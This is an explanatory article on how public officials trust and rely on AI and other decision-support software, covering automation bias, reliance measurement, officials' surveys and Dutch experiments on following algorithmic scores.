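# How public officials judge AI decision-support systems: trust, uncritical acceptance, and comparison with rule-based and optimisation software

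## What kinds of software advise officials, and what does it mean to trust them?

A decision-support system is software that gives a person a recommendation, score, ranking or plan and leaves the decision to that person. Public bodies use such systems to choose which tax returns to audit, which restaurants to inspect, which families to visit and which benefit claims to pay. An official is someone a public body employs to make or prepare these decisions, and officials who deal with individual cases, such as benefit caseworkers, are called front-line officials. Researchers and legislators worry that officials may accept the software's output without question, or may ignore advice that would have improved the decision. Both failures are harder to recognise than they sound, partly because "the software" can mean very different programs and "trust" can mean an opinion or an action.

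### Four tools in one benefits office

Imagine an office that pays a housing benefit. Its staff use four programs.

A *rule-based system* works out what benefits a claimant is entitled to by comparing their income, rent, savings and household members with conditions that people have copied from the statute into code. It then returns a result such as "eligible" and a monthly amount. Its mistakes come from coding or data entry. If a programmer entered the savings limit wrongly, every claimant near that limit gets the wrong result each month until somebody who knows the statute finds the error. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, give the benefits platforms of Florida, Texas and California as examples, and trace their failures mostly to wrongly coded rules. Correctly coded rules can also cause problems. A neutral-looking rule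 that refuses benefits after six months of continuous unemployment can disadvantage women on maternity leave, and thousands of intersecting rules can be too complex for any one person to follow.

A *predictive model* estimates the chance that a claim is fraudulent. Developers give it old claims and the results of past investigations, and the model learns which features were associated with fraud. For a new claim it produces a number, say 30%. Even if that number is right on average, 70 of every 100 claimants who receive it are honest, so an error in one case doesn't necessarily mean the program is faulty. The model also reflects earlier staff's choices about whom to investigate, because the old data cover only those people. A well-known example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania, which uses past child-welfare records to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child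 abuse or neglect.

An *optimisation tool* plans the week's home visits. Managers supply the list of claims, the staff available, travel times, limits such as working hours, and an objective, for instance the largest sum of overpayments found per hour. The program searches for the plan that scores best on that objective within those limits. Even if the calculation is correct, the plan can be bad because the objective left something out. Claimants in remote villages, for example, may never get a visit because the drive lowers the score. Wrong inputs can also lead to a bad plan, such as one that allows twenty minutes for visits that take an hour.

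A *language-model assistant* reads and writes text. A caseworker can paste in a long letter from a claimant and ask for a summary, or ask in plain words whether a student can claim. The assistant answers in fluent prose, but it may leave out an important sentence from the letter or state a rule that does not exist. New York City's MyCity chatbot, launched to guide business owners through local regulation, wrongly suggested that employers could take some of their workers' tips.

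What counts as wrong advice depends on the tool. An official can check an entitlement against the statute and a summary against the letter. A fraud score can only be checked against a long run of claims, because one honest claimant with a score of 30% doesn't prove the score wrong. To show that a visit plan is wrong, someone has to produce a better plan or argue that it had the wrong objective. Offices also link these tools. For example, the visit planner may use the fraud scores, in which case a mistake in the fraud model reaches the official as a visit in the timetable.

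### Which of them count as AI

Only some of this office's software counts as AI under European Union law. The AI Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer how to produce its outputs. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give the fullest official reading of that definition, though they are not binding. They exclude software that only executes rules written by people, so the entitlement calculator would normally fall outside the definition. But they include expert systems, which draw conclusions from rules and facts that human experts have encoded. A large eligibility program could plausibly resemble either. The fraud model is AI on this reading, but a program that only projects last year's average is not. Generated text counts as the output of an AI system.

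The visit planner is hard to classify. The Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques of AI, but excludes from its definition some systems that speed up or approximate established optimisation methods. It also treats many years of settled use as a sign that a program does no more than basic data processing. *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, a critique by the Irish civil-liberties group ICCL, objects that the Commission makes this exclusion while accepting elsewhere that an AI system's explicit objective may be to optimise a cost function. The objection has force, because the law could treat two offices' planners differently even though they do the same job, simply because one office bought a newer technique.

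Researchers also use the term "AI" inconsistently. Some papers in this field apply it to rule-based programs, while others reserve it for software that learns from data. Rystrøm and colleagues sort public-sector systems into five classes: hand-coded systems, learned models that experts can inspect, learned models that they cannot, general-purpose systems such as language models, and agentic systems that act over several steps on their own. Optimisation has no class of its own. They applied this scheme to 91 much-cited papers from 2019 to 2025 and found that 50 (55%) gave too little detail to classify the system under study. In 41%, at least one conclusion was broader than the system studied could support.

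Surveys face the same difficulty. An official who uses the entitlement calculator every day may answer yes or no to a question about "AI at work", depending on whether she thinks the calculator counts as AI, so two countries with identical software could report different rates of use. This ambiguity also complicates any claim that officials treat AI differently from older programs, a contrast that some experiments have measured directly. It is safer to check which of the four tools the participants in each study were dealing with, or believed they were.

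### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

Researchers distinguish trusting a program from relying on its advice, though ordinary speech uses "trust" for both. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review in the journal *Human Factors*, Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve her goals when she is uncertain and has something to lose. Reliance is what she then does, which also depends on her intentions and the circumstances of her job. A caseworker may think little of a fraud score but accept it because sixty files are waiting and each override requires a written justification. Another may think highly of the score but never open it for lack of time.

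Trust can be too high or too low for what a tool can do, which Lee and See call overtrust and distrust. It can also fail to distinguish between the cases a tool handles well and those it handles badly. Suppose the entitlement calculator works well for employees and badly for the self-employed. An official who trusts it moderately for everyone has a reasonable opinion of it on average but still relies on it in the wrong cases. She would do better to trust it for employees and doubt it for the self-employed. A survey question about how much she trusts "the system" cannot show whether she makes this distinction.

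Much of this vocabulary comes from aviation and from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Pilots and ships' crews had left automatic systems in control while those systems failed. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, for example, drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots in computerised cockpits. Their paper, *Automation bias*, gives that name to the errors people make when they use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

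Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the tool did not flag it, such as a change in the household that the calculator did not pick up. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation without checking it or despite evidence against it. For example, a caseworker might accept the tool's report of undeclared income even though a payslip in the file disproves it. Automation bias is the closest research term to "blind trust", but it describes what people do, and they may do it without trusting the tool very much.

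*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which students underestimated an automated aid's accuracy but still often followed its wrong directives. Eighty students each worked through 100 events in a simulated flight task, and half of the students had the aid, which monitored the task for them. They knew that the aid could fail and that their gauges never did. On six events the aid gave no prompt, and the students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the six, compared with 0.18 for students working without it. On six others the aid gave a wrong directive, which the students followed 3.92 times on average. Asked afterwards how often the aid's directives had been correct, they gave an average estimate of about 82%, when the true figure was 94%. They still got more events right overall than the students without the aid, 88.67 compared with 83.68. Caseworkers do very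 different work, so these error rates can't be applied to them, but the result does show that a person's stated opinion of an aid is not enough to tell how much she relies on it.

*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite failure, in which a person rejects a tool's advice even when following it would lead to better decisions. The term became common in management research, where experiments found that people who see an algorithm make a mistake may lose confidence in it faster than in a human adviser who makes the same mistake. Earlier writers on automation used a broader term, *disuse*. Lee and See give the example of paper mills where some operators rejected the automated controllers.

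*Selective adherence* means following advice mainly when it fits what one already believes. A caseworker who suspects the self-employed, for example, accepts high fraud scores for them and explains away low ones. Her overall acceptance rate may still look ordinary. *Michael is better than Mehmet* explores selective adherence in hiring, where recruiters' stereotypes can determine which recommendations they follow.

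Language-model assistants also raise the question of whether fluent, assured text makes automation bias more likely. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats this as plausible, but none of the studies it identified tested it directly.

### Why a count of agreements cannot show blind trust

These failures fall short of *appropriate reliance*, which means following a tool when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Counting how often officials agree with a tool is a misleading way to measure this, as an invented example shows.

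A tool gives yes-or-no advice on 100 claims and is right on 80. Official A accepts all 100 recommendations. Officials B and C each accept 80, though not the same 80.

| Official | Right recommendations followed (of 80) | Wrong recommendations followed (of 20) | Total agreements | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| B | 75 | 5 | 80 | 90 |
| C | 64 | 16 | 80 | 68 |

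B decides 90 cases correctly, 75 by following right recommendations and 15 by overriding wrong ones. C decides 68 correctly, 64 by following and 4 by overriding. Both have an override rate, the share of recommendations that an official rejects or changes, of 20%. But C follows four-fifths of both the right and the wrong recommendations, as she would if she rejected one in five recommendations at random. Official A, who accepts every recommendation, decides 12 more cases correctly than C does.

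With this tool and 80 agreements, the number of correct decisions could be anywhere from 60 to 100. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) also shows that when a tool is right two-thirds of the time and users follow it two-thirds of the time, their accuracy can range from 33.3% to 100%. The range narrows as people accept more of the advice, and disappears when they accept all of it.

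A second problem lies in the word "followed". B may have reached many of her 80 answers before she looked at the tool. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore measure reliance only where the two disagree. Their reliance level is a conditional probability,

γ = Pr(final decision = tool's answer | tool's answer ≠ person's own answer).

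Official D notes her own answer before she sees the tool's recommendation. Her initial answers are right in 70 of the 100 cases, and they match the tool's in 70. She keeps her answer whenever the two match, and switches to the tool's answer in 10 of the 30 disagreements. Her final answer therefore agrees with the tool's in 80 cases, the same number as for B and C, but her reliance level is only 10 out of 30.

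For D to be right 70 times and the tool 80, the tool must be right in 20 of the 30 disagreements and D in 10. If 7 of her 10 switches corrected a mistake of her own and 3 abandoned a right answer, the disagreements fall into the four outcomes set out in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) as follows: 7 of correct reliance on the AI, 3 of over-reliance, 7 in which she rightly kept her own answer, and 13 in which she wrongly kept it. D therefore accepted the tool's help in 7 of the 20 cases where she needed it (35%) and kept her own answer in 7 of the 10 where she should have (70%).

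D finishes with 74 correct decisions, more than she gets alone but fewer than the tool gets alone. On the usual definition she is equally too credulous and too stubborn, since she accepted 13 wrong recommendations and rejected 13 right ones. In ten of the 13 wrong acceptances, however, she had made the same mistake herself, so the tool did not change her decision.

Guo and colleagues would divide her shortfall differently. If the files hold enough information to settle every disagreement, an ideal decision-maker would switch 20 times and get 90 cases right. Someone who switched only 10 times, but always in the right cases, would get 80 right. D therefore loses 10 cases by switching too seldom, which they call reliance loss, and another 6 by switching in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. They divide each loss by the gain that ideal use of the two sources offers over the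 better source alone, which here is also 10 cases, so her losses come to 1.0 and 0.6. On this account, D under-relies. The remedy for reliance loss would be better information about the tool's overall accuracy, and the remedy for discrimination loss would be more reason or opportunity to study the file.

Their account also answers the objection that the usual definition unfairly judges officials by hindsight. If a tool is right 95 times in 100 and the file contains no warning sign, accepting its advice is sensible even on the five occasions when it is wrong. But their account requires more demanding measurement, because researchers need to know the right answer, the official's own answer before she saw the advice, and what she could have learned from the file. A benefits office seldom has all three. It learns whether a claim was fraudulent mainly by investigating it, and the recommendation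 may already be on the screen when the caseworker opens the file, in which case she never gives an independent first answer.

Laboratory studies can ask participants for an answer before showing them the system's advice, but mostly they have not done this with professionals. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed the 22 papers, out of 729 search results, that met its conditions, which included an objective measure of appropriate reliance. Twenty of the 22 used novices. Raees and Papangelis also warn that some researchers call reliance "demonstrated trust", so a paper with trust in its title may have measured what people did, what they felt, or a mixture.

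### Discretion and the duty to give reasons

All of these measures work only if a decision has a right answer, but many public decisions leave room for judgement. For example, housing-benefit law may allow a late claim if the claimant had "good cause", and the caseworker must decide whether a fortnight in hospital qualifies. The room for judgement that law and management leave to an official is called *discretion*.

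Software moves discretion away from the official who handles the case. Rystrøm and colleagues describe how rule-based systems shift it into the code, so that whoever turns "good cause" into a list of accepted reasons has settled thousands of future cases. With a fraud model, the manager who sets the score that triggers an investigation exercises much of the judgement. With the visit planner, whoever sets the objective does so. A language-model assistant can narrow the official's discretion without anyone deciding that it should, as when its summary omits the hospital stay. In all these cases, the official may still make the final decision but have little discretion left.

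Errors also matter more here than in most commercial settings. A shopper who dislikes a website's recommendations can go to another shop, but a claimant whom the benefits office refuses has no other office to apply to. The example of B and C also treated all errors as equal, yet a wrongful refusal that may lose a family its home is worse than a wrongful payment that loses the budget some money. An official could reasonably accept a tool's approvals quickly and examine its refusals with care, and a single accuracy figure would not reflect that distinction.

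Rystrøm and colleagues point out that administrative law in most democratic systems requires officials to give reasons for consequential decisions to the people affected. With the entitlement calculator, an official can usually cite the rule. A fraud score shows only that a claimant statistically resembles past offenders, which is not itself an offence. With the planner, the reason for a late visit is that the timetable as a whole scored better that way. The language-model assistant will write a well-worded reason on request, but nothing guarantees that the text reflects the actual basis of the recommendation. If the caseworker signs it unread, the claimant may end up appealing against a reason that played no part in the decision.

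## What do officials say about AI when they are asked?

Public employees surveyed in 2025 and 2026 were more optimistic than alarmed about AI. Most expected it to improve public services, and many already used a chatbot or drafting tool at work. In most of the surveys that covered this question, support was lower when the software would judge an individual. Answers also varied with respondents' rank and experience, and with what they took "AI" to mean.

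### Optimism about services, doubts about the tools

*Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2025 survey of 3,362 public-sector workers in the UK, the United States, South Africa and seven EU countries. About 65% of respondents were optimistic about the use of AI in their field of work. The share was 75% among those who had used AI and below 40% among those who had not. It was above 80% in South Africa and between 50% and 65% elsewhere. More than 70% of all respondents were concerned about security and privacy, so at least a third must have been both optimistic and concerned. More than half thought bias could be a serious problem in their field.

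British civil servants gave similar answers. *Adopt, Innovate, Transform* (Otto and Donaghy, 2026), a report for the Fabian Society think tank, surveyed 2,067 members of the FDA, a union for public-service managers and professionals, in August and September 2025. It asked how far they agreed with statements about "AI tools and systems". Sixty-two per cent agreed that AI would improve how their department serves the public, and 17% disagreed. Fewer (46%) thought it would improve their own job satisfaction. Forty-one per cent wanted their department to adopt AI faster, and 34% were against it. According to the review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a 2024 study by Giraldi, Rossi and Rudawska also found positive attitudes among Italian civil servants, who saw AI as adding to their roles rather than replacing them.

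These questions were about AI's general promise, and a manager who believes that AI will improve her department can still doubt the summary on her screen. *Using it, not trusting it* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports a smaller survey that did cover trust, in which the trade publication Futurescot questioned 130 staff from Scottish government bodies, councils, the NHS, other public services and charities. Three-quarters used their organisation's approved AI tools, but the average rating for trust in AI was 4.5 out of 10. Opinion was split, with 44% giving a score of four or below and 42% giving six or above, though only nine people gave eight or more. Almost nine in ten distrusted AI's tendency to make things up. One NHS digital specialist did not "trust" the models but still found them useful.

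### Which tasks officials would hand over

The Scottish staff were willing to let AI draft a letter, but far less willing to give it power over a decision about someone's benefits or care. American officials drew a similar distinction before chatbots were common. *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2021) surveyed 690 US local officials in October 2020 and weighted their answers to represent local officials nationally. The officials rated nine uses of AI on a scale from "very unsupportive" to "very supportive". The table shows net support, the share in favour minus the share against, for eight of them. The ninth, decisions about the transplant list, also had more opponents than supporters.

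| Use of AI | Net support (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Planning for the impact of natural disasters | +45 |
| Surveillance of military targets | +38 |
| Surveillance of criminal suspects | +20 |
| Responding to emergency (911) calls | +18 |
| Use of military force | −12 |
| Job selection and promotion for local officials | −25 |
| General monitoring of the population | −27 |
| Decisions about prison sentences | −32 |

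This order may reflect officials' objection to software that judges a particular person, especially when that person could be themselves. High stakes alone can't explain it, because disasters and emergency calls are matters of life and death. But the short descriptions don't specify the AI's role. An official who opposed AI in "decisions about prison sentences" may have imagined a program that sentences people, and might have accepted one that advises a judge.

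Two surveys of American local government found most interest in AI uses that give residents information. *Artificial Intelligence in Local Government*, by ICMA, an association of local-government managers, reports 635 responses from April and May 2024, mostly from chief administrators and their assistants. Respondents could pick up to three areas where AI had the most potential. Fifty-five per cent chose resident engagement, such as a chatbot for common questions, and 38% chose policy work such as budget modelling. Croce and Siddiki of Syracuse University surveyed 52 municipal officials in New York State, a third of whom reported existing use of AI tools. *New Research*, a summary by the state's association of counties (NYSAC), reports that these officials were most comfortable with internal uses and with AI that gives constituents information. Rural officials were more apprehensive about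 AI in deliberation and decision-making, and stressed human judgement. With 52 respondents in all, that difference is only suggestive.

Appian's *Is UK Public Sector Maximising the Impact of AI?* (2026) reports much greater willingness to delegate. In its survey, 67% of 1,000 UK public-sector workers were comfortable with AI selecting cases for tax or benefit compliance checks without human oversight. The figure needs caution because Appian sells software and has a commercial interest in such results. Still, respondents may regard choosing whom to check as administrative, because a person can look into the case afterwards, although the selected claimant has to go through the investigation either way. Only 40% of 1,000 citizens asked the same question were comfortable, so polls of the public would be a poor guide to what officials think.

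### Managers and the people they manage

Senior staff tend to be more enthusiastic than junior staff. In the ten-country survey, 73% of supervisors were optimistic about AI in their field, compared with 60% of other workers. Appian found a wider gap, with 87% of director-level leaders but only 40% of workers in administrative roles expecting AI to improve public services over the next five years. Some of this difference may come from experience, since Esnaashari and colleagues also found that 84% of supervisors had used AI at work, compared with 68% of non-supervisors.

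In *AI adoption in public administration* (*Government Information Quarterly*), Haesevoets and colleagues report an experiment on AI in internal management, where the software affects public employees themselves. They examined how willing managers were to introduce AI for various management practices, and how willing other employees were to accept it. They distinguished AI that supports a human decision from AI that shares in the decision or makes it alone. Respondents were generally sceptical and preferred AI in the supporting role.

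Respondents were also more hesitant about AI in practices that call for interpersonal skills than in those that call for technical ones. Drawing up a staff rota, for example, would be more technical than talking to a colleague about poor performance. Managers were slightly more inclined to introduce extensive AI involvement than employees were to accept it, particularly for the technical practices. A department that hears only from its managers could therefore overestimate staff support for AI in technical tasks, where it seems least controversial.

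The gap may not come from rank alone, because managers considered introducing a system for others, while employees considered being subject to one. A manager might well answer like an employee if her own superior proposed to assess her with AI. For the same reason, the experiment can't show how a caseworker would regard a fraud score, which assesses a claimant and doesn't affect the caseworker's career.

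### Does experience create confidence?

In the ten-country survey, 75% of AI users were optimistic, compared with fewer than 40% of non-users, and this gap is larger than the one between ranks. Using AI may have made people more optimistic, or optimistic people may have been more likely to try it. Esnaashari and colleagues point out that they surveyed people only once, so their data can't separate these explanations.

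The Scottish answers suggest that attitude influences use. Twenty of the 130 respondents had access to approved tools but chose not to use them. Their average trust score was 1.7, and 16 of them considered AI largely hype or thought its risks outweighed its benefits. The average for the other 110 would be about 5. But some of the twenty may have lost trust because they tried the tools and were disappointed.

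Horowitz and Kahn likewise found that officials who reported more use of AI were more supportive of five of the nine uses in the table's survey, including emergency calls and disaster planning. These associations were statistically significant at the lenient 10% level. The association was not significant for prison sentences or general monitoring of the population. Concern about algorithmic bias, by contrast, predicted lower support for all nine uses. The measure of experience was very broad, combining use of AI at work or at home with use of music and film services that recommend what to play next. An official who used Netflix could therefore count as more experienced than one who did not, and the measure does not show whether either had worked with a risk score or seen one fail.

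Officials' opinions of AI can also change after very little exposure to it. In user research published by the UK government's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO, 2025), several civil servants named a single presentation, conversation or case study that had got them excited about AI. Surveys held the week before and the week after such a presentation could give different results even if nobody had used a new tool.

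### Five viewpoints in Estonia

In the master's thesis *Trust Me, Trust Me Not*, Paciaroni (2022) studied how people connected with four Estonian AI projects combine their opinions, which an average trust score doesn't show. The projects were a model that identifies patients who could benefit from extra primary care, a set of tools for personalised teaching, an assistant that assesses the risk in emergency calls about car accidents, and a model that predicts long-term unemployment. The 14 participants included managers, analysts, teachers and two general practitioners.

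Each participant ranked the same 39 statements about AI and trust from −3 to +3. Only a fixed number of statements could go at each rank, so nobody could agree strongly with everything. Paciaroni then used factor analysis to group participants with similar rankings, an approach called Q-methodology. The analysis produced three factors. Two of them had participants at opposite ends, and splitting those two gave five viewpoints in all. On one of the split factors, the two sides disagreed about whether a system becomes more reliable when its makers involve the people it affects, a question both sides considered important.

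People in the same job did not necessarily share a viewpoint. The two general practitioners' rankings had a correlation of only 0.12, where 1 means identical rankings. One of them was much closer to a user trainer at the unemployment insurance fund (0.41). But the closest pair (0.59), a teacher and a project manager, both worked in education. The 14 participants were chosen for their variety, so the results can show that such viewpoints exist, but not how common they are among Estonian officials.

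The education project manager also compared AI with older software that optimises workloads. The manager thought AI systems "less corruptible", then added, "But again, blind trust? No." The manager would not blindly trust any process, person or system. This principle is clearly stated, but the interview does not record how the manager acts when a system makes a recommendation.

### Why stated trust is weak evidence of behaviour

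Respondents often had to guess what "AI" covered. Esnaashari and colleagues defined decision-support AI as systems that "directly support medical decision-making", for example by predicting risk. Yet only 20% of their respondents worked in healthcare, while 34% worked in education. Of the education workers, 30% reported using decision-support AI, so many of them must have counted systems that didn't fit the definition. The surveys of European managers had a similar problem. Grimmelikhuijsen and Tangi surveyed managers in seven EU countries for *What factors influence perceived artificial intelligence adoption by public managers?* (2024). The European Commission's slides for that study, *What factors influence perceived AI adoption by public managers?* (2024), list search engines among the examples of AI, and almost every office would count as using AI on that definition.

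In the ten-country survey, 68% of respondents had used generative AI, but outside South Africa only 25% to 32% had used decision-support AI. Across all the countries, 19% of respondents in social welfare and housing had used decision-support AI. Many respondents were probably thinking of a chatbot when they said they were optimistic about AI, so their optimism may have little to do with the tools that advise on cases.

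The respondents were also not a representative sample of officials. Esnaashari and colleagues recruited theirs through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and used an English questionnaire in every country. They did not weight the results, and they warn that people comfortable with digital tools may be over-represented. Many of their respondents were teachers and health workers, who may not make administrative decisions. Otto and Donaghy's respondents were all union members, and most of ICMA's were senior administrators, who seldom handle individual cases.

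Some respondents had no tool to judge, so their answers were partly predictions of how they would feel about one. About half of those who answered ICMA's question on current uses reported none of the uses listed. In Estonia, half of Paciaroni's participants came from the education and emergency projects, neither of which had a tool in regular operation.

Surveys with a fixed list of answers can also miss a concern. ICMA asked people to choose up to three of the "most urgent implications" of AI use, and 567 replied. Seventy per cent chose AI-generated misinformation that influences public policy, 56% chose public perception and trust, and 47% chose cyberattacks. The list had no option for wrong recommendations or for staff who follow them too readily, so the survey can't show whether administrators worry about either. The trust option referred to the public's trust, not the administrators'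 own.

People may also give answers that make them look well informed. When Esnaashari and colleagues asked about official guidelines by name, 8% of British respondents claimed to know the UK government's framework for generative AI, but so did 9% of Americans and nearly 30% of South Africans. The researchers warn that respondents probably overstated their awareness. Respondents who exaggerate their knowledge of guidelines may also overstate how carefully they check recommendations.

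Officials who support a technology are not always as willing to use it themselves. Horowitz and Kahn asked local officials whether they supported driverless cars as policy and whether they would ride in one. Support for the policy was stronger than willingness to ride among 39% of them, and weaker among only 10%. The question about riding measured stated intention, since no one had to ride in a driverless car.

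Officials' reports of harm are also limited to the errors they notice. According to the FDA's *Back civil servants to ‘rewire Whitehall’, report urges*, 79% of the union members in Otto and Donaghy's survey were at least slightly concerned about AI in their organisation. Only 3% gave examples of something that had gone wrong, while 56% gave hypothetical ones. The Fabian Society concludes that the concerns reflect poor communication and consultation more than widespread harm. That may be right, but a benefits caseworker who accepts a misleading fraud score may never learn that it was misleading, and so could not report it.

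People who report low trust in a tool don't necessarily use it cautiously either, as Skitka's flight experiment showed. A caseworker who rates her trust at four out of ten might check every recommendation or accept them all. To find out, researchers would have to look at her decisions in cases where the tool is wrong.

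## Do officials follow AI advice uncritically in experiments?

In experiments, researchers control what the tool recommends and what else the participant knows. In three Dutch school experiments, between 5% and 12% of participants followed an algorithm's score that conflicted with a written report. Dutch police officers trusted a tool more when its advice fitted ordinary police thinking, and cadets at the US military academy followed wrong AI advice less often than young civilians. These results don't suggest blind trust. But the school experiments put the contrary evidence right beside the score, and some participants may have relied on the tool too little.

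### Choosing which teacher to let go

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, asked participants to imagine sitting on the board of a Dutch secondary school. Three teachers had finished a trial year, the school could keep only two, and participants had to choose which one to let go. For each teacher, a table gave a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting her future performance. The researchers told a random half of the participants that a self-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and told the rest that consultants had. Both groups read that the method was 95% accurate.

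The score and the evaluation always disagreed about who was weakest. In one version, the chemistry teacher had the lowest score, a 4, although the personnel officer called her teaching excellent and her classes did very well in the national exams. The physics teacher scored 8, but her classes' results were well below the national average, and the officer thought she did not meet the school's requirements. Participants who dismissed the chemistry teacher had followed the score. The idea for the scenario came from the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job because of an algorithmic score despite her good record.

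Alon-Barkat and Busuioc included the consultants because people may defer to any number that seems to come from an expert, whether human or algorithm. They defined automation bias as following the algorithm more than the consultants. This comparison tests whether people defer more to algorithms, but it can't show on its own whether they are uncritical. Officials who accepted every score from both sources would show no automation bias on this measure. The overall share who followed the score therefore matters as much as the difference between the groups.

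Study 1 took place in February 2020 with 605 Dutch citizens from an online panel. They were not officials, but Dutch school boards include lay volunteers such as parents, so they could face this task in real life. Of those who saw the algorithm's score, 11.5% (34 people) followed it, compared with 11.9% (37 people) of those who saw the consultants' score. About four in five participants in each group dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation. The odds of following the algorithm were 0.96 times the odds of following the consultants, where 1 would mean no difference. The 95% confidence interval for this odds ratio, roughly the range of values that fit the data, was 0.58 to 1.58.

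In March 2020 the researchers repeated the task with 904 other citizens. Of these, 10.8% followed the algorithm and 9.5% followed the consultants, an odds ratio of 1.16 (interval 0.75 to 1.80). With the two samples combined, the shares were 11.1% and 10.5%. Neither study found evidence that people deferred to the score because an algorithm had produced it.

### A Moroccan-Dutch surname

Study 2 also tested for selective adherence based on ethnic stereotypes. For about half of the participants, the teacher with the lowest score had the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. For the others, all three teachers had typical Dutch surnames. The analysis covered the 792 participants of Dutch descent. When the lowest-scoring teacher was El Amrani, 12.3% (47 people) followed the score and dismissed her, compared with 8.6% (35 people) when she had a Dutch name.

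The odds ratio was 1.50, but its confidence interval of 0.95 to 2.40 includes 1, which would mean no difference. The result was statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which checks for a difference only in the predicted direction (p = 0.042, compared with 0.083 on the usual two-sided test). The researchers had grounds for using a one-sided test because they had registered their prediction in advance, but the evidence is still weak. Among the 473 participants who correctly remembered what score they had seen and who had produced it, the gap was smaller (9.5% compared with 7%) and no longer significant.

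Looking at the algorithm and the consultants separately weakens the case further. The table shows the share of participants who followed the score in study 2 and in a later study of civil servants that used the same names.

| Participants and source of the score | Lowest-scoring teacher has a Dutch name | Lowest-scoring teacher is El Amrani |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens, algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens, consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
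| Civil servants, algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had expected an algorithm to widen the gap, because people might feel free to act on a prejudice when the advice seemed objective. Instead, nearly all of the gap among citizens came from the consultants' score, and the gap with the algorithm's score was one percentage point. The difference between these two gaps may be chance (p = 0.147), and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that selective adherence occurs with both kinds of advice. A more cautious reading is that citizens were somewhat harsher on El Amrani overall, and that study 2 does not show this for algorithmic advice alone.

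Some participants may also have been more willing to dismiss El Amrani whatever her score, which would be discrimination but not selective use of advice. The researchers would need cases in which she did not have the lowest score to tell the two apart. Their registered plan included one, in which the teacher with the worst written evaluation had the Moroccan name, but they dropped it after the first wave of data.

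Other research does support the idea of selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe experiments by Green and Chen in which laypeople predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Participants followed an algorithm more closely when it rated a Black defendant as high-risk or a white defendant as low-risk. A study of court records in Kentucky suggests that judges did something similar.

### The same choice put to civil servants

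The participants in Study 3, held in February 2021, were 1,345 Dutch civil servants from ministries, provinces, municipalities, water boards, the armed forces and the police (41% of those invited). They all saw the version of the task with the strongest conflict, in which the lowest-scoring teacher had the best evaluation. Only 4.8% followed the algorithm's score, compared with 8.6% for the consultants' score. These officials therefore gave the algorithm less weight than they gave human experts (odds ratio 0.54, interval 0.34 to 0.83).

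Managers' odds of following the score, averaged over both sources, were about half those of other staff (interval 0.25 to 0.92), even though managers tend to be more enthusiastic about AI in surveys.

The effect of the surname also reversed. Among participants of Dutch descent, 5.0% followed the score when the lowest-scoring teacher was El Amrani and 8.3% when she had a Dutch name, an odds ratio of 0.57 (interval 0.35 to 0.91). Civil servants were more lenient towards El Amrani with both sources of advice (see table).

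Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute both results mainly to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which tax officials wrongly accused families of fraud, using a risk model that took account of nationality. The scandal had brought down the government a few weeks before the survey. A third of the participants named it when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among the 498 participants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap between the two sources was smaller and not significant (6.9% for the algorithm and 8.8% for the consultants).

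That last comparison is weaker than it looks, because with only 498 people, fewer than one in ten of whom followed the score, the researchers could easily have missed a real gap. They also tested directly whether familiarity changed the effect of the algorithm, and the result was not significant (p = 0.138). Officials who know about government algorithms may differ from their colleagues in other ways, such as their work or their interest in politics. The scandal is a reasonable explanation for the distrust of the algorithm, but the data don't rule out that Dutch civil servants already preferred human experts.

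Alon-Barkat and Busuioc consider three reasons why civil servants did not treat El Amrani more harshly. Professional training might have taught them to overcome prejudice, but the researchers doubt this because other studies have found discrimination among trained officials. Participants may also have given the answer that made them look fair, particularly as their invitation came from a panel with links to the government. The researchers find this plausible, but favour a third explanation, that the scandal had made officials sincerely more alert to discrimination.

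Their data can't show which of the last two explanations is right. An official who had learned from the scandal and one who only wanted to appear fair would both be lenient towards El Amrani, whether the score came from an algorithm or from consultants. A survey of civil servants from before the scandal would have shown whether their behaviour had changed. Study 2 is a poor substitute because its participants were citizens and on average eight years younger. The difference matters because an official who only wants to look fair in a survey may decide differently in real cases.

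### Sensible caution or too little reliance?

In all three studies, at least 88% of participants did not follow the algorithm's score, even though the researchers had described the method as 95% accurate. If this meant that the score identifies the weakest of three teachers 95 times in 100, and the evaluation's mistakes were independent of the score's, a participant should prefer the evaluation only if she thought it was right more than 95% of the time. Few personnel officers are that reliable, so on this reading most participants showed algorithm aversion.

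There are good reasons to doubt that conclusion. The instructions did not explain what "95% accurate" meant for a score from 1 to 10, and participants may not have believed the figure. The evaluation contained directly relevant facts, such as exam results, while the score came without reasons. A board that dismissed an excellent teacher because of an unexplained score of 4 would also struggle to justify the decision to her. Most importantly, the exercise had no right answer, so it can show how much weight participants gave the score but not whether they relied on it appropriately.

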